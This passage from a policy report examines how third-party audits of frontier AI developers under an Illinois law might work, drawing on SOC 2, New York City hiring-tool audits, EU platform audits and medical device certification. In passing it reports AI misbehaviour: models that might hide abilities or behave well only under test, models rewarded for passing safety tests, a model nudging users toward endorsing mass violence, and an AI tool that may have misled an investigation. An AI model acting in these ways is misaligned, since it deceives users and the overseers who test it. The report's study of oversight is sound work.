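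According to AICPA figures, which combine SOC 1 and SOC 2, the share of SOC engagements that reviewers found nonconforming rose from 7% in 2022 (15 of 214) to 16% in 2023 (37 of 236) and 19% in 2024 (41 of 216). The rate for all types of engagement together was 12% or 13% each year. The SOC rise would be too large to attribute to chance if the samples were random, but they weren't. Because of the three-year review cycle, the 2022 and 2024 figures also mostly cover different firms.

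The true rate could be higher, because peer reviewers miss some problems. The AICPA has experts re-examine some of the high-risk engagements that peer reviewers have already checked. In its random samples from 2022 to 2024, the experts found 75 nonconforming engagements, of which the original reviewers had caught 48, or 64%. If reviewers missed SOC problems equally often, the 2024 rate would be about 30% instead of 19%. This is a rough estimate, because most of the re-examined engagements were audits of employee benefit plans and government funding. The figures also leave out providers who sign reports without a license or without enrolling in peer review, and these may include the worst providers.

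An audit firm generally chooses and pays its own peer reviewer, which creates the same conflict of interest as a company paying its own auditor. Reviewers are also getting scarce. Nearly half of those who do the most reviews are over 60, according to an AICPA strategy proposal reproduced in the New York State Education Department's *Peer Review Oversight Committee Meeting Agenda* (2026).

State officials don't always have a clear view of peer review. In a draft of the New York State Education Department's *2025 Peer Review Oversight Committee Report* (2026), the committee complained that AICPA rules and a lack of transparency impeded its monitoring. It had asked for a complete list of firms to compare with the state's own records, and the AICPA couldn't provide one. A state that leaves oversight of AI auditors to a professional body would need its own right to that body's records.

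### The allegations against Delve

Delve, a compliance-software start-up valued at $300 million, promised to use AI to get companies through SOC 2 quickly. In March 2026, DeepDelver's *Delve* (2026) alleged that the company was writing auditors' conclusions itself and having accounting firms rubber-stamp them. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reported that DeepDelver is the pseudonym of a former client and that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator had removed Delve from its directory.

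The main evidence was a leaked spreadsheet with links to draft reports. DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 drafts and found the same distinctive sentence in 493 of them. All 259 Type 2 drafts had identical test results for several controls, including the same missing word. Some drafts contained the auditor's conclusions before the client had described its system. DeepDelver also said that Delve cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 and included extra services when a client threatened to go to a competitor.

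Delve denied the accusations in its *Response to Misleading Claims*, saying that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports, and that overlapping text is normal because the whole industry uses templates. Later, in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, its chief executive, Kaushik, said that an attacker had bought the product under false pretenses and stolen data for a smear campaign. He also conceded that Delve had grown too fast and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". The company offered customers free re-audits, dropped some audit firms from its network and stopped any automation that touched auditors' work.

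Templates could well explain why the companies' controls read alike, but they are a weaker explanation for identical test results. For instance, every Type 2 draft stated that the company had lost no customers during the period, so the auditor couldn't test whether it deleted departing customers' data. If each company had a 5% chance of losing a customer, the chance that none of the 259 did would be about one in 590,000. But these were drafts, and an auditor could have tested each company and replaced the standard text before signing. The files are therefore strong evidence that someone wrote results in advance, but weaker evidence about what the auditors did afterward.

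The accusations came to light through a leak rather than peer review. Peer reviewers nationwide examined only 216 SOC engagements in 2024, fewer than half the number of SOC 2 drafts in the spreadsheet, and a reviewer who opened one of a firm's files couldn't have seen that it matched hundreds of others. The AICPA has since changed its advice. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, reviewers who see warning signs should compare several reports from the same firm, often about five, and treat identical risk assessments and sample sizes as a failure to meet professional standards.

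Outsiders could run a similar check on frontier audits in Illinois. SOC 2 reports are confidential, so few people see two from the same firm. Illinois developers must publish redacted audit reports, so anyone could compare an auditor's reports on different developers, or on the same developer in successive years, if the redactions leave enough text.

### SOC 2 and the Illinois audit compared

| | SOC 2 Type 2 report | Illinois frontier audit |
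|---|---|---|
| Scope | The company draws the boundary | The act sets the subject matter |
| Standard | AICPA criteria, met through the company's own controls | The act's requirements, including compliance with the company's own framework |
| Who can sign | A licensed accountant | A third party with "demonstrated competence" |
| Who sees the findings | Customers and others the company gives the report to | The developer in full; the public and state with redactions |
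| Who checks the auditor | Peer reviewers and state accountancy boards | No designated body |

Illinois handles scope better because it requires a developer's framework to cover unreleased model weights. The developer in the example therefore couldn't leave out its research cluster altogether, but it could still word its promises narrowly.

In both cases the auditor tests a company largely against rules the company wrote, and a clean result doesn't show that the rules are sufficient. A company might keep its promise to review its access list every month, but a thief with a stolen password could steal data within an hour, between reviews. Similarly, a developer might promise extra safeguards for any model that passes a test of whether it can help build biological weapons. If the test is too hard, a dangerous model could fail it and be released without those safeguards, and the auditor could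 still truthfully report that the developer had followed its framework.

SOC 2 goes somewhat further here, because the accountant must judge whether the controls are suitable for meeting outside criteria. Brundage and colleagues want frontier auditors to be able to set their own criteria, instead of only validating methods the company has chosen. That would make a clean report mean more, but it would require auditors with enough expertise to tell a developer that its test is badly designed.

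SOC 2 is still a good model in several ways. Pawlicki says most SOC reports are done properly, and even in 2024 peer reviewers found no material departure from standards in 81% of those they checked. The common format lets a customer find the boundary, the tests and the exceptions in any company's report. Accountants also routinely handle confidential evidence, such as access lists and network diagrams, and share detailed results with a limited group of readers. Illinois does not provide for this kind of limited sharing. Letting state officials or insurers read the full audit report in confidence would give someone other than the developer a chance to question it.

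SOC 2 also grew without a law requiring it, because customers kept asking for it. Delve alone claimed more than 1,700 customers. But accountants already had experience with SAS 70, an earlier kind of report on service companies' controls that they had issued since 1992. The same skills would help a frontier auditor check who can access the model weights, but would help much less in judging a test for dangerous capabilities, for which no comparable body of practice exists.

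## Earlier laws that required new kinds of audit

SOC 2 had years to grow, but Illinois will create demand for frontier audits on a fixed date. Similar laws already exist in New York City, which requires audits of hiring software, and in the European Union, which requires audits of large online platforms. The EU also made the private certifiers of medical devices requalify under stricter rules, which left manufacturers in a long queue for certification.

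### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated tools to choose people for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The law was due to take effect in January 2023, but the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces it, was still writing the rules. The department postponed enforcement twice and began on July 5, 2023.

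The audit is mostly arithmetic. The auditor works out how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, then divides each group's rate by the rate of the group selected most often to get an "impact ratio". If the tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.7. The law sets no minimum ratio. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), employers don't have to act on a poor result, although they must still obey laws against discrimination.

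Specialist start-ups such as BABL AI and employment consultancies such as DCI Consulting did some of these audits. A small team can do one if it has the right data, so a shortage of auditors doesn't seem to have held the law back. Missing data was a bigger obstacle, because many employers don't record applicants' race and gender. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also didn't settle how an auditor should get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it.

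Few employers published the audits or notices that New York City's law required. In *NYC AI Audit Law*, Fleischer-Black found audit results from only five companies in the law's first months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted audits and 13 had posted notices to candidates.

These numbers don't measure how many employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes the city's definition, under which a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than anything else, or uses it to override other conclusions. A company whose recruiters look at a software score alongside a résumé and an interview can decide that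 the score isn't the most important factor and skip the audit. An outsider who finds no audit on a company's website can't tell whether the company uses no such software, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or is violating it.

Employers also had a reason to interpret the law narrowly. Posting a ratio of 0.7 gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, while a company that posts nothing risks a penalty of up to $1,500 per violation per day only if the city notices. Enforcement depended on complaints, and DCWP had received none at the time of the Cornell study *Null Compliance*, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*. The lack of complaints isn't surprising, since candidates who never get a notice may not know that software scored them.

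In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. DCWP hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The Comptroller's staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of them never reached DCWP. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

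### Large online platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks compliance with dozens of duties, from handling complaints to labeling advertisements, and must reach reasonable assurance, the higher of the two usual levels of confidence.

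The DSA gives auditors much stronger access rights than the Illinois act does. As Zornetta (2026) explains in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, a platform must give auditors access to its data, documents, computer systems, testing environments, staff and premises. The DSA's independence rules are also stricter. The auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. As in Illinois, the fee can't depend on the result.

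All 19 services that the EU first designated were audited in 2024. EY, Deloitte and KPMG did 17 of the audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI, a specialist firm, audited Wikipedia. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (DSA Observatory, 2025) notes that EY alone audited five of the eight social media platforms. EY and Deloitte audited services owned by existing clients. EY audited Facebook, Instagram and Google's services while also auditing the accounts of Meta and Alphabet, and Deloitte audited Bing and LinkedIn, which belong to its longtime client Microsoft.

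The hardest part for auditors was judging compliance with duties that nobody had clearly defined. Platforms must assess and reduce "systemic risks", for example to public health or civic discourse, but the law doesn't specify how much reduction is enough. The European Commission left the criteria open even though large audit firms had asked for clearer ones, warning that if auditors wrote their own, the results would be hard to compare and auditors' independence could suffer.

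Most auditors responded by checking procedures, confirming that a platform had a documented process for assessing risks and had linked each risk to a countermeasure. For example, a platform must assess risks before it launches a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks. In at least three audits, by three different firms, the auditor recommended a clearer internal policy on when to do this but didn't decide whether any feature launched that year should have triggered an assessment. A frontier AI auditor could easily treat a developer's promise to retest a model after a "significant" change the same way.

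Auditors also disagreed about narrower duties. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares how auditors at eight platforms handled a rule on disclosing paid influencer posts. All eight platforms passed, although the auditors seemed to understand the rule differently and tested it with varying rigor.

### What the DSA auditors concluded

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds.

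| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Services with published audits | 19 | 23 |
| Audits with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
| Individual duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Individual duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Individual duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinions look severe because a platform can get a negative one for failing a single duty. When four in five platforms get a negative opinion, it does little to separate good platforms from bad ones, so readers need the results for each duty. This is a reason to pay more attention to the list of deviations in an Illinois report than to its verdict on whether the developer "substantially complied".

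Even the results for individual duties depend on how one counts. Zornetta's figures for the first round add up to 1,305 conclusions. Auditors found full compliance in 1,063, partial compliance in 93 and noncompliance in 39, and reached no verdict in the other 110. KPMG's 11% matches these figures if it includes partial compliance and leaves out the cases without a verdict. That reading would fit an audit report that Google (2025) published, which labels partial compliance "negative – except for". Noncompliance alone makes up only 3% of the conclusions.

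Of the 110 cases without a verdict, 53 concerned duties that the Commission was already investigating. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG had advised auditors to withhold judgment in many such cases, because the Commission might have evidence the auditors hadn't seen. Albert suspects the auditors were also worried about liability if the Commission later contradicted them. As a result, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok got no opinion on their systemic-risk duties, the area where regulators had the most concerns.

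FTI ignored this advice when it audited X. It was the only first-round auditor to give negative opinions on systemic risk. It reported that X had claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but failed to produce it. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the Commission's investigation, and then hired BDO, a member of the industry group. BDO followed the group's advice and gave no conclusion where the Commission was investigating. X had nine negative findings in the first round and none on individual duties in the second.

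X broke no rule by changing auditors and may have had other reasons for doing so, but the switch resembles the opinion-shopping that critics of the auditee-pays model predict. It can't explain most of the overall decline in negative findings, because X accounted for only nine of the 132 full or partial failures in the first round. Platforms may have improved, particularly on simple duties such as publishing a contact address. KPMG, which sells DSA audits, favors this explanation. But auditors may also have become more lenient or changed their methods. Wikipedia kept the same auditor and went from no negative findings in the first round to the highest share of negative findings of any service in the second.

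Strong access rights didn't guarantee deep testing either. Zornetta found that most auditors relied heavily on the platforms' existing processes and internal documents, with little sign of independent testing. She could read only the public versions of the reports, which often describe methods vaguely, so some auditors may have done more than she could see. FTI was willing to criticize its client, X, but wrongly concluded that X gave outside researchers the access to public data that the law requires. The Commission disagreed, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million for several breaches of its transparency duties, including this one.

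Auditors have more to measure against in the third round, which is still being published. The Commission issued guidelines on protecting children in July 2025, and *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that most platforms now compare their practices with them. Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its whole site, arguing that this would push users toward less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and found it noncompliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub hasn't changed its position in response, and any further pressure will have to come from the Commission.

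OpenAI will soon have a DSA auditor too. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on August 31, 2026, and OpenAI must comply with the extra duties by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May. The audit won't examine how OpenAI secures its model weights, but before the Illinois duty begins in 2028, it should give the company some of the practice that Alphabet, Meta and X already have in collecting evidence for an outsider.

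### Medical devices

Manufacturers of most medical devices that carry more than minimal risk need a certificate from a "notified body" before they can sell in the EU. Notified bodies are mostly private companies that national authorities have approved, and the manufacturer chooses and pays one. The EU had about 80 of them in the early 2010s. Then it emerged that a French company with a valid certificate had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone. Regulators tightened their checks on notified bodies, and some left the market. The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation made the rest reapply under stricter requirements for expertise and independence. It also required notified bodies to visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years.

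Approving the certifiers took much longer than lawmakers had planned. *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), from the certifiers' trade association Team-NB, reports only 18 approved bodies in 2020, three years after the regulation was adopted, then 25 in 2021, 36 in 2022 and 42 in 2023. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2024* (2025) reports 50 in 2024.

The number of bodies also overstates capacity. At the end of 2025, 33 of Team-NB's 41 members had each issued fewer than 300 certificates under the new rules, and the median was 68. The eight busiest must therefore have issued at least about 70% of the 17,260 certificates. A newly approved certifier may need years to take on a full share of the work.

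By November 2022, more than 17,000 certificates issued under the EU's old medical device rules were due to expire within about two years, and pending applications outnumbered completed ones by more than four to one (McCarty 2022, *Survey of EU notified bodies shows backlog of device applications still growing*). Hospitals could have lost products they relied on. The EU had already delayed the new regulation by a year, to May 2021, because of the pandemic. In 2023 it let many older devices stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk, if the manufacturer applied for a new certificate by May 2024.

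The queue has only recently stopped growing. Notified bodies had received 28,489 applications and issued 12,177 certificates by February 2025, according to *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices*. By October, Chen (2026) reports, the totals were 33,175 and 17,549. The gap between them therefore shrank by about 700 in eight months, to roughly 15,600. At that pace of about 670 certificates a month, clearing it would take almost two years even if nobody applied for another certificate. (Some of those applications were rejected or withdrawn, so the real queue is somewhat shorter.)

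Manufacturers also contributed to the delays. Most certifications take more than a year, but on average 58% of that time is spent waiting for the manufacturer, according to IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*. The most common reason for refusing an application was that it was incomplete. Companies also had to learn what the new rules required. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, describes a study for the Commission in which more than half of device companies had reduced their product ranges to cope with the rules.

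### What these cases suggest for 2028

New York City and the EU's device regulators postponed their deadlines when the rules or certifiers weren't ready. The DSA audits started on time, but the Commission didn't publish its detailed rules for auditors until February 2024, almost six months into the first audited year. Illinois seems more likely to follow the DSA's path, because its start date doesn't depend on whether anyone has written standards or approved auditors. The first auditors will then have to develop criteria during the audits, probably by checking procedures. Developers and auditors could reduce this problem by publishing proposed criteria in 2027 and inviting criticism before the first audit begins.

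Lawmakers might also find a shortage harder to notice in Illinois. Everyone could see that there were too few device certifiers, because a manufacturer can't sell its device without a certificate. A developer without an audit can keep selling its model and risk a fine, or it can hire an unsuitable auditor, so a shortage of good auditors could produce superficial reports instead of a queue. If Illinois does need to postpone its deadline, it could copy the EU's condition and give extra time only to developers that have already signed a contract with an auditor.

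The small number of frontier developers makes a backlog on the European scale very unlikely. FTI's first audit of X took just over five months, according to the dates in FTI Consulting (2024). If an audit of a frontier developer took ten experts five months, auditing five developers would take 250 person-months, or about 21 people working full-time for a year. Auditing all five at once would take 50 people. Recruiting a few dozen experts is much easier than building an industry that can handle 33,000 applications, but auditing a frontier developer requires rarer skills than calculating impact ratios does.

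Because the law covers so few companies, it should also be easier to catch a developer that skips its audit. The attorney general can check a handful of websites and ask why a report is missing. The revenue threshold is harder to dispute than New York City's definition of a hiring tool, although a developer knows much better than outsiders how much computing it used to train a model. Judging the quality of the reports will be harder. New York City officials missed most of the potential problems in audits that were largely simple division, and Illinois officials will have redacted reports on a much more technical subject.

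X's change of auditor suggests another inexpensive safeguard. When a listed American company replaces its financial auditor, it must promptly tell the public and disclose any serious recent disagreements with the old one. The former auditor must then state in a public letter whether it agrees with the company's account. The Illinois act has no such requirement, so in 2029 a developer could replace an auditor that had criticized it without explaining why.

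## How many qualified AI auditors there are

Nobody keeps an official count of AI auditors. California's registry won't become compulsory until 2029, and the Illinois act doesn't create one. The closest substitute is a list of the outside organizations that already test frontier models, most of which are small research groups.

### The specialist evaluators

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, lists 25 technical and 7 operations staff on its website, not counting its leadership and policy team. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, though it uses a lot of free model access. Nearly all its income comes from donors, with a little from a contract to advise the EU's AI Office. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments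 in six months.

That makes METR well funded for a nonprofit evaluator, but its output is still modest. Its 2026 publications include five assessments of particular models or safety practices, all at Anthropic or OpenAI. METR describes its work as measurement research, evaluations, incident investigations and other published assessments, and doesn't mention compliance audits. If it took on an Illinois audit and kept its rule against company money, its donors would have to pay for the work. The act requires a developer to retain an auditor but doesn't seem to forbid an auditor from working for free.

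AVERI, the think tank that Miles Brundage co-founded, had raised $7.5 million by its launch in January 2026, when Brundage named a team of seven, including himself. AVERI wants to run the first few pilot audits and leave large-scale auditing to others.

Several other groups have some of the necessary skills:

- Transluce, the nonprofit lab that Jacob Steinhardt leads, studies how models behave and builds tools for examining them.
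- Apollo Research, based in London, specializes in testing whether models deceive or scheme against the people who use them.
- SecureBio, a nonprofit, works on biological risks.
- Gray Swan, a security start-up, attacks models to find weaknesses and sells this service to developers. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, which would be an obvious problem if Gray Swan wanted to audit OpenAI.
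- FAR.AI, a nonprofit, tests among other things whether models will manipulate people. According to Founders Pledge, which gave it $500,000 for this work, FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would try to talk users into endorsing mass violence. Google then built its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance with such requests by more than 50 percentage points.

If METR and these five groups each had 25 technical staff, they would have 150 in total. This estimate is rough because the groups differ in size and many of their staff would rather do research than check access logs. Not everyone who measures AI is a potential auditor. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, mostly studies trends and capabilities. It received $22.7 million from the foundation Coefficient Giving in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Support us*. Coefficient Giving also funds AVERI, so if it cut its funding,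 several of these organizations could be hurt at once.

Larger companies are starting to enter the field. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) named METR, SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture as its outside evaluators, and reported early talks with Hugging Face and others. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company they examine and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture can put far more people on a project than any nonprofit, but in December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic that included training about 30,000 of its staff on Claude. The partnership doesn't necessarily make a company of Accenture's size dependent on Anthropic, but Deloitte has the same kind of tie, and a stricter law than Illinois's might prohibit such ties.

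UL Solutions, an Illinois company best known for certifying electrical products, also has many staff who know how to inspect a company. Like Accenture and the Big Four, it would have to hire or borrow most of its expertise in frontier AI, probably from the groups above.

### Government institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute may well have more money for testing frontier models than any private evaluator. Its US equivalent, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Neither is a realistic candidate for the Illinois audits, because both are government bodies with their own priorities and a state can't order them to take on work for a private company.

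Government bodies can help private auditors by publishing methods and training people who later leave, but they also compete for the same experts and sometimes hire the same organizations. The British institute helps fund METR, which also advises the EU's AI Office. Founders Pledge argues that the AI Office lacks the capacity to enforce its rules on manipulation, and FAR.AI is developing tests for a consortium that works for the AI Office. Adding up the staff of every public and private body would therefore overstate the available capacity, because nonprofits supply much of the governments' capacity.

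According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, the EU also appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts in June 2026. The panel can alert the European Commission to a dangerous model, which lets the Commission open an investigation, but it doesn't audit companies.

### Which developers Illinois will cover

Demand for auditors depends on how many companies meet both the computing and revenue tests in the Illinois law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, probably do. Microsoft and Amazon easily have the revenue and may have trained a large enough model. A Chinese company such as Alibaba or ByteDance could bring the total to eight, if Illinois could enforce the law against it. This list is partly guesswork, because developers usually keep their training figures secret.

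A recent exception to that secrecy has made the computing test look less reliable. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), his colleague Sam McCandlish added that the 10^26 threshold could miss quite capable models. McCandlish said relying on it alone had already left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules.

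Anthropic probably still qualifies, because one model above the threshold is enough. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" still allows for Anthropic's largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, to have used more.

The bigger problem is that the audit may not cover most of a developer's models. The Illinois act defines a frontier model by the same 10^26 threshold, and the duties that the auditor checks mostly concern frontier models. For instance, a developer must publish a report with each new frontier model, but not with a smaller model that is nearly as capable. An auditor could therefore spend four months at Anthropic and find full compliance without having to examine most of the Claude models released that year. Anthropic could apply its framework to all of them anyway, but another developer might not. A company that trained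 efficiently enough could also stay under the threshold and never need an auditor.

Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the compute threshold for large developers to 10^25 operations. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes it trains its models more efficiently. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a 10^25 threshold could burden smaller developers and give the richest labs an advantage. He contrasts the proposal with the roughly 10^27 operations associated with leading models (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Anthropic's disclosure four days later suggests that 10^27 is a poor guide to what a leading model needs.

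Sacks's worry about small companies applies less in Illinois, where the $500 million revenue test would still exempt them. But Illinois would need more audit capacity, because more companies would need an auditor and each audit would have to cover more models.

### How many people the audits need

If eight developers each needed an audit every year, and each audit took ten people four months, the audits would take 8 × 10 × 4 = 320 person-months a year. That would require about 27 full-time people if the audits were spread evenly over the year, or 80 if all eight happened at once.

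| Assumptions | Person-months a year | People if spread over the year | People if all at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight developers, ten auditors each, four months | 320 | 27 | 80 |
| Only five developers | 200 | 17 | 50 |
| Twelve developers, after a lower computing threshold | 480 | 40 | 120 |
| Eight developers, twenty auditors each | 640 | 53 | 160 |

These figures hold only if auditors spend all their time auditing. If they spent a quarter of it on training, leave and finding clients, the 27 would become 36.

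Even if METR stopped all its other work, its entire named technical staff would fall just short of the 27. The six specialist groups together could probably supply 27 people, but 80 would be more than half of the estimated 150.

 

The Illinois act sets no date for finishing an audit, so developers could stagger theirs. If they all wanted a report on the calendar year, as companies do for their accounts, the work would bunch up in the first few months of the following year.

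Other laws may increase demand for the same auditors. In mid-2026 California legislators were considering yearly audits of companion chatbots, according to an Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813. A federal discussion draft would require checks of frontier developers twice a year, which could nearly double the figures in the table.

### The scarce skills

Much of an Illinois audit calls for fairly common skills. Thousands of accountants and security consultants know how to sample an access log or test whether a second person approved each request. Far fewer people can judge whether a test for dangerous capabilities was any good. That requires knowing how developers train models and how a model might hide an ability or behave well only when it seems to be under test. Some audits will also need a biologist who understands weapons risks, or a security expert who knows how a foreign intelligence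 service would try to steal model weights.

Requiring an audit team to mirror the development team role for role, a rule Maurice Chiodo described to Krywko, would make the shortage much worse. The rule seems too strict for Illinois, where the auditor mainly checks whether a company followed its own framework, because many development roles have little to do with that. It is more convincing for a deeper audit, since an auditor who has never trained a model with reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards, may not notice that a company rewarded its model for passing the company's own safety tests.

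Even then, the rule concerns roles, not headcount. If each audit needed a biologist for two weeks, one biologist could serve all eight developers in 16 weeks, provided she had no conflict of interest with any of them.

Auditors also have to protect what they learn. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they did not access anything sensitive, but a small nonprofit that held details of a developer's defenses would be an attractive target.

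Developers want to hire the same experts as auditors do, and can pay them more. Senior researchers at the leading developers can earn over $1 million a year, much of it in shares, which an independent auditor can't offer. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, writes in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR has to compete directly with developers for staff because developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on the details of how they trained a model.

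If each of the 27 auditors cost $1 million a year, the eight audits would cost $27 million a year, or about $3.4 million each, which would still be a small expense for the developers. Donors would find the total harder to sustain, since METR's $71 million would cover it for a little over two and a half years.

People in the field also change employers. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), which urges California to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem, reports that by its publication in November, one of its writers had joined Anthropic, another had joined California's emergency services office, and an adviser, Dean Ball, had gone to OpenAI. In January, Brundage had listed Ball as an adviser to AVERI.

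### Is a mandate premature?

The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" in a letter opposing AB 1405. They said the field lacked comprehensive audit standards, robust rules for auditors' conduct and enough resources for such complex work. The Assembly committee instead concluded from the letter that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit and by what standards, which the two California bills were meant to supply.

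The Business Software Alliance thought even that was too early. It argued that California should first decide which uses of AI need outside verification, and that a state scheme might lock in particular methods before the field had matured. It preferred risk management programs and impact assessments, which companies carry out themselves. Those are useful, but they can't replace an audit, which is needed because outsiders can't tell whether a company's own account is true.

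Cotra (2026) makes a more troubling version of the argument in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Ajeya Cotra is on the technical staff of METR, an evaluator, but was giving her own views. She thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. She considers these valuable roles for outsiders to aim for, but developers rarely make structured claims about risk that someone could cleanly confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control.

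The NYU Stern Center replies that a mandate will create its own supply of auditors, which is plausible in terms of headcount. A few dozen people is not many, and the field was already attracting money before any mandate took effect. When the EU required audits of large platforms, the big accounting firms were ready to do them on time.

That reply doesn't answer Cotra's objection, because hiring more people doesn't produce a method that nobody has invented. In 2028 an auditor should be able to establish that a developer ran the tests it promised and acted on the results, but it may still be impossible to tell whether a good result means that the model is safe. That isn't a strong reason to delay the Illinois audits, which mostly check whether developers did what they promised, but it is a reason for auditors to state plainly that they haven't determined whether the model is safe. Brundage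 worries that demand could also lead auditors to churn out low-grade work to meet unrealistic deadlines and make a profit.

### Ways to add capacity

The Business Software Alliance would like California to build on accreditation, in which a recognized body confirms that an auditor is competent. It notes that the international committee for AI standards has already published more than 20 standards. Accreditation would help a new firm prove itself to developers, but it doesn't train anyone, and it may at first reduce the number of auditors. Three years after the EU tightened its rules for medical device certifiers, only 18 had qualified. Anthropic's June proposals combine standards and possible licensing with funding for new organizations that want to become evaluators, which seems a better approach.

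Consortia could do more in the short run. An accounting firm might test the access controls and sign the report, while METR examined the model's abilities and SecureBio the biological risks. The Illinois act allows this, since the auditor can contract with experts. The evaluators have also begun to organize. METR helped launch the AI Evaluator Forum, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and Brundage calls the forum's first standard an early "bronze standard". But each member of a consortium may vouch only for its own part, so someone has to know enough about the whole audit to notice, for example, that the biologists tested a different version of the model from the one the company released.

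Developers' internal auditors could do some of the routine work. Financial auditors already rely on internal auditors' work to a limited extent, after checking its quality. If internal auditors did a third of the testing in the example, the outside work would fall from 320 person-months to about 213, or 18 full-time people. But internal auditors answer to the developer, so the outside auditor would need to repeat a sample of their tests and make the important judgments itself.

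AI tools could save the most time. When METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, it used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read more than 70,000 messages exchanged by about 1,200 agents, and finished in six days. At two minutes a message, one person would have needed more than 2,300 hours, or over a year of full-time work. But METR couldn't rule out that the model had misled it. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote METR's report, called the investigation a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge said the field was using flawed tools to make up for "completely inadequate human time".

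Auditors can limit that risk by checking the tool's work. If people reread 300 randomly chosen messages that the model had marked harmless and found no mistakes, they could be about 95% confident that it had misjudged fewer than 1% of all the messages it had marked harmless. With 70,000 messages, that could still leave several hundred errors, and even one could be important. A second model from another developer would be less likely to make the same mistakes or to be biased in the first model's favor.

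In Illinois, a developer may be able to stop an auditor from using another company's AI model to review its material, because the developer controls copying. Few companies would want a rival's model to read their security logs. An auditor who needed AI to get through the material might therefore have to use the developer's own model.

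## How much access an auditor needs: experiments and assurance levels

Even a well-staffed audit team can judge only what the developer lets it see. How much access it needs depends on the question it has to answer.

### What each kind of access can answer

An auditor with only a public interface uses the model as a customer would, by typing into a chat window or sending requests from a program. This is enough to learn whether the product refuses a dangerous request. But as Casper, Kolt and colleagues point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), it doesn't let an auditor study the model separately from the filters that block certain inputs and outputs. The auditor therefore can't tell how safe the model would be if the filters failed.

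To find out what a thief could do with the model, the auditor needs a version without the safeguards. The developer can switch off the filters and supply a "helpful-only" model, which doesn't refuse requests. If that version gives no useful help with a biological weapon, this is much better evidence than a refusal from the public product.

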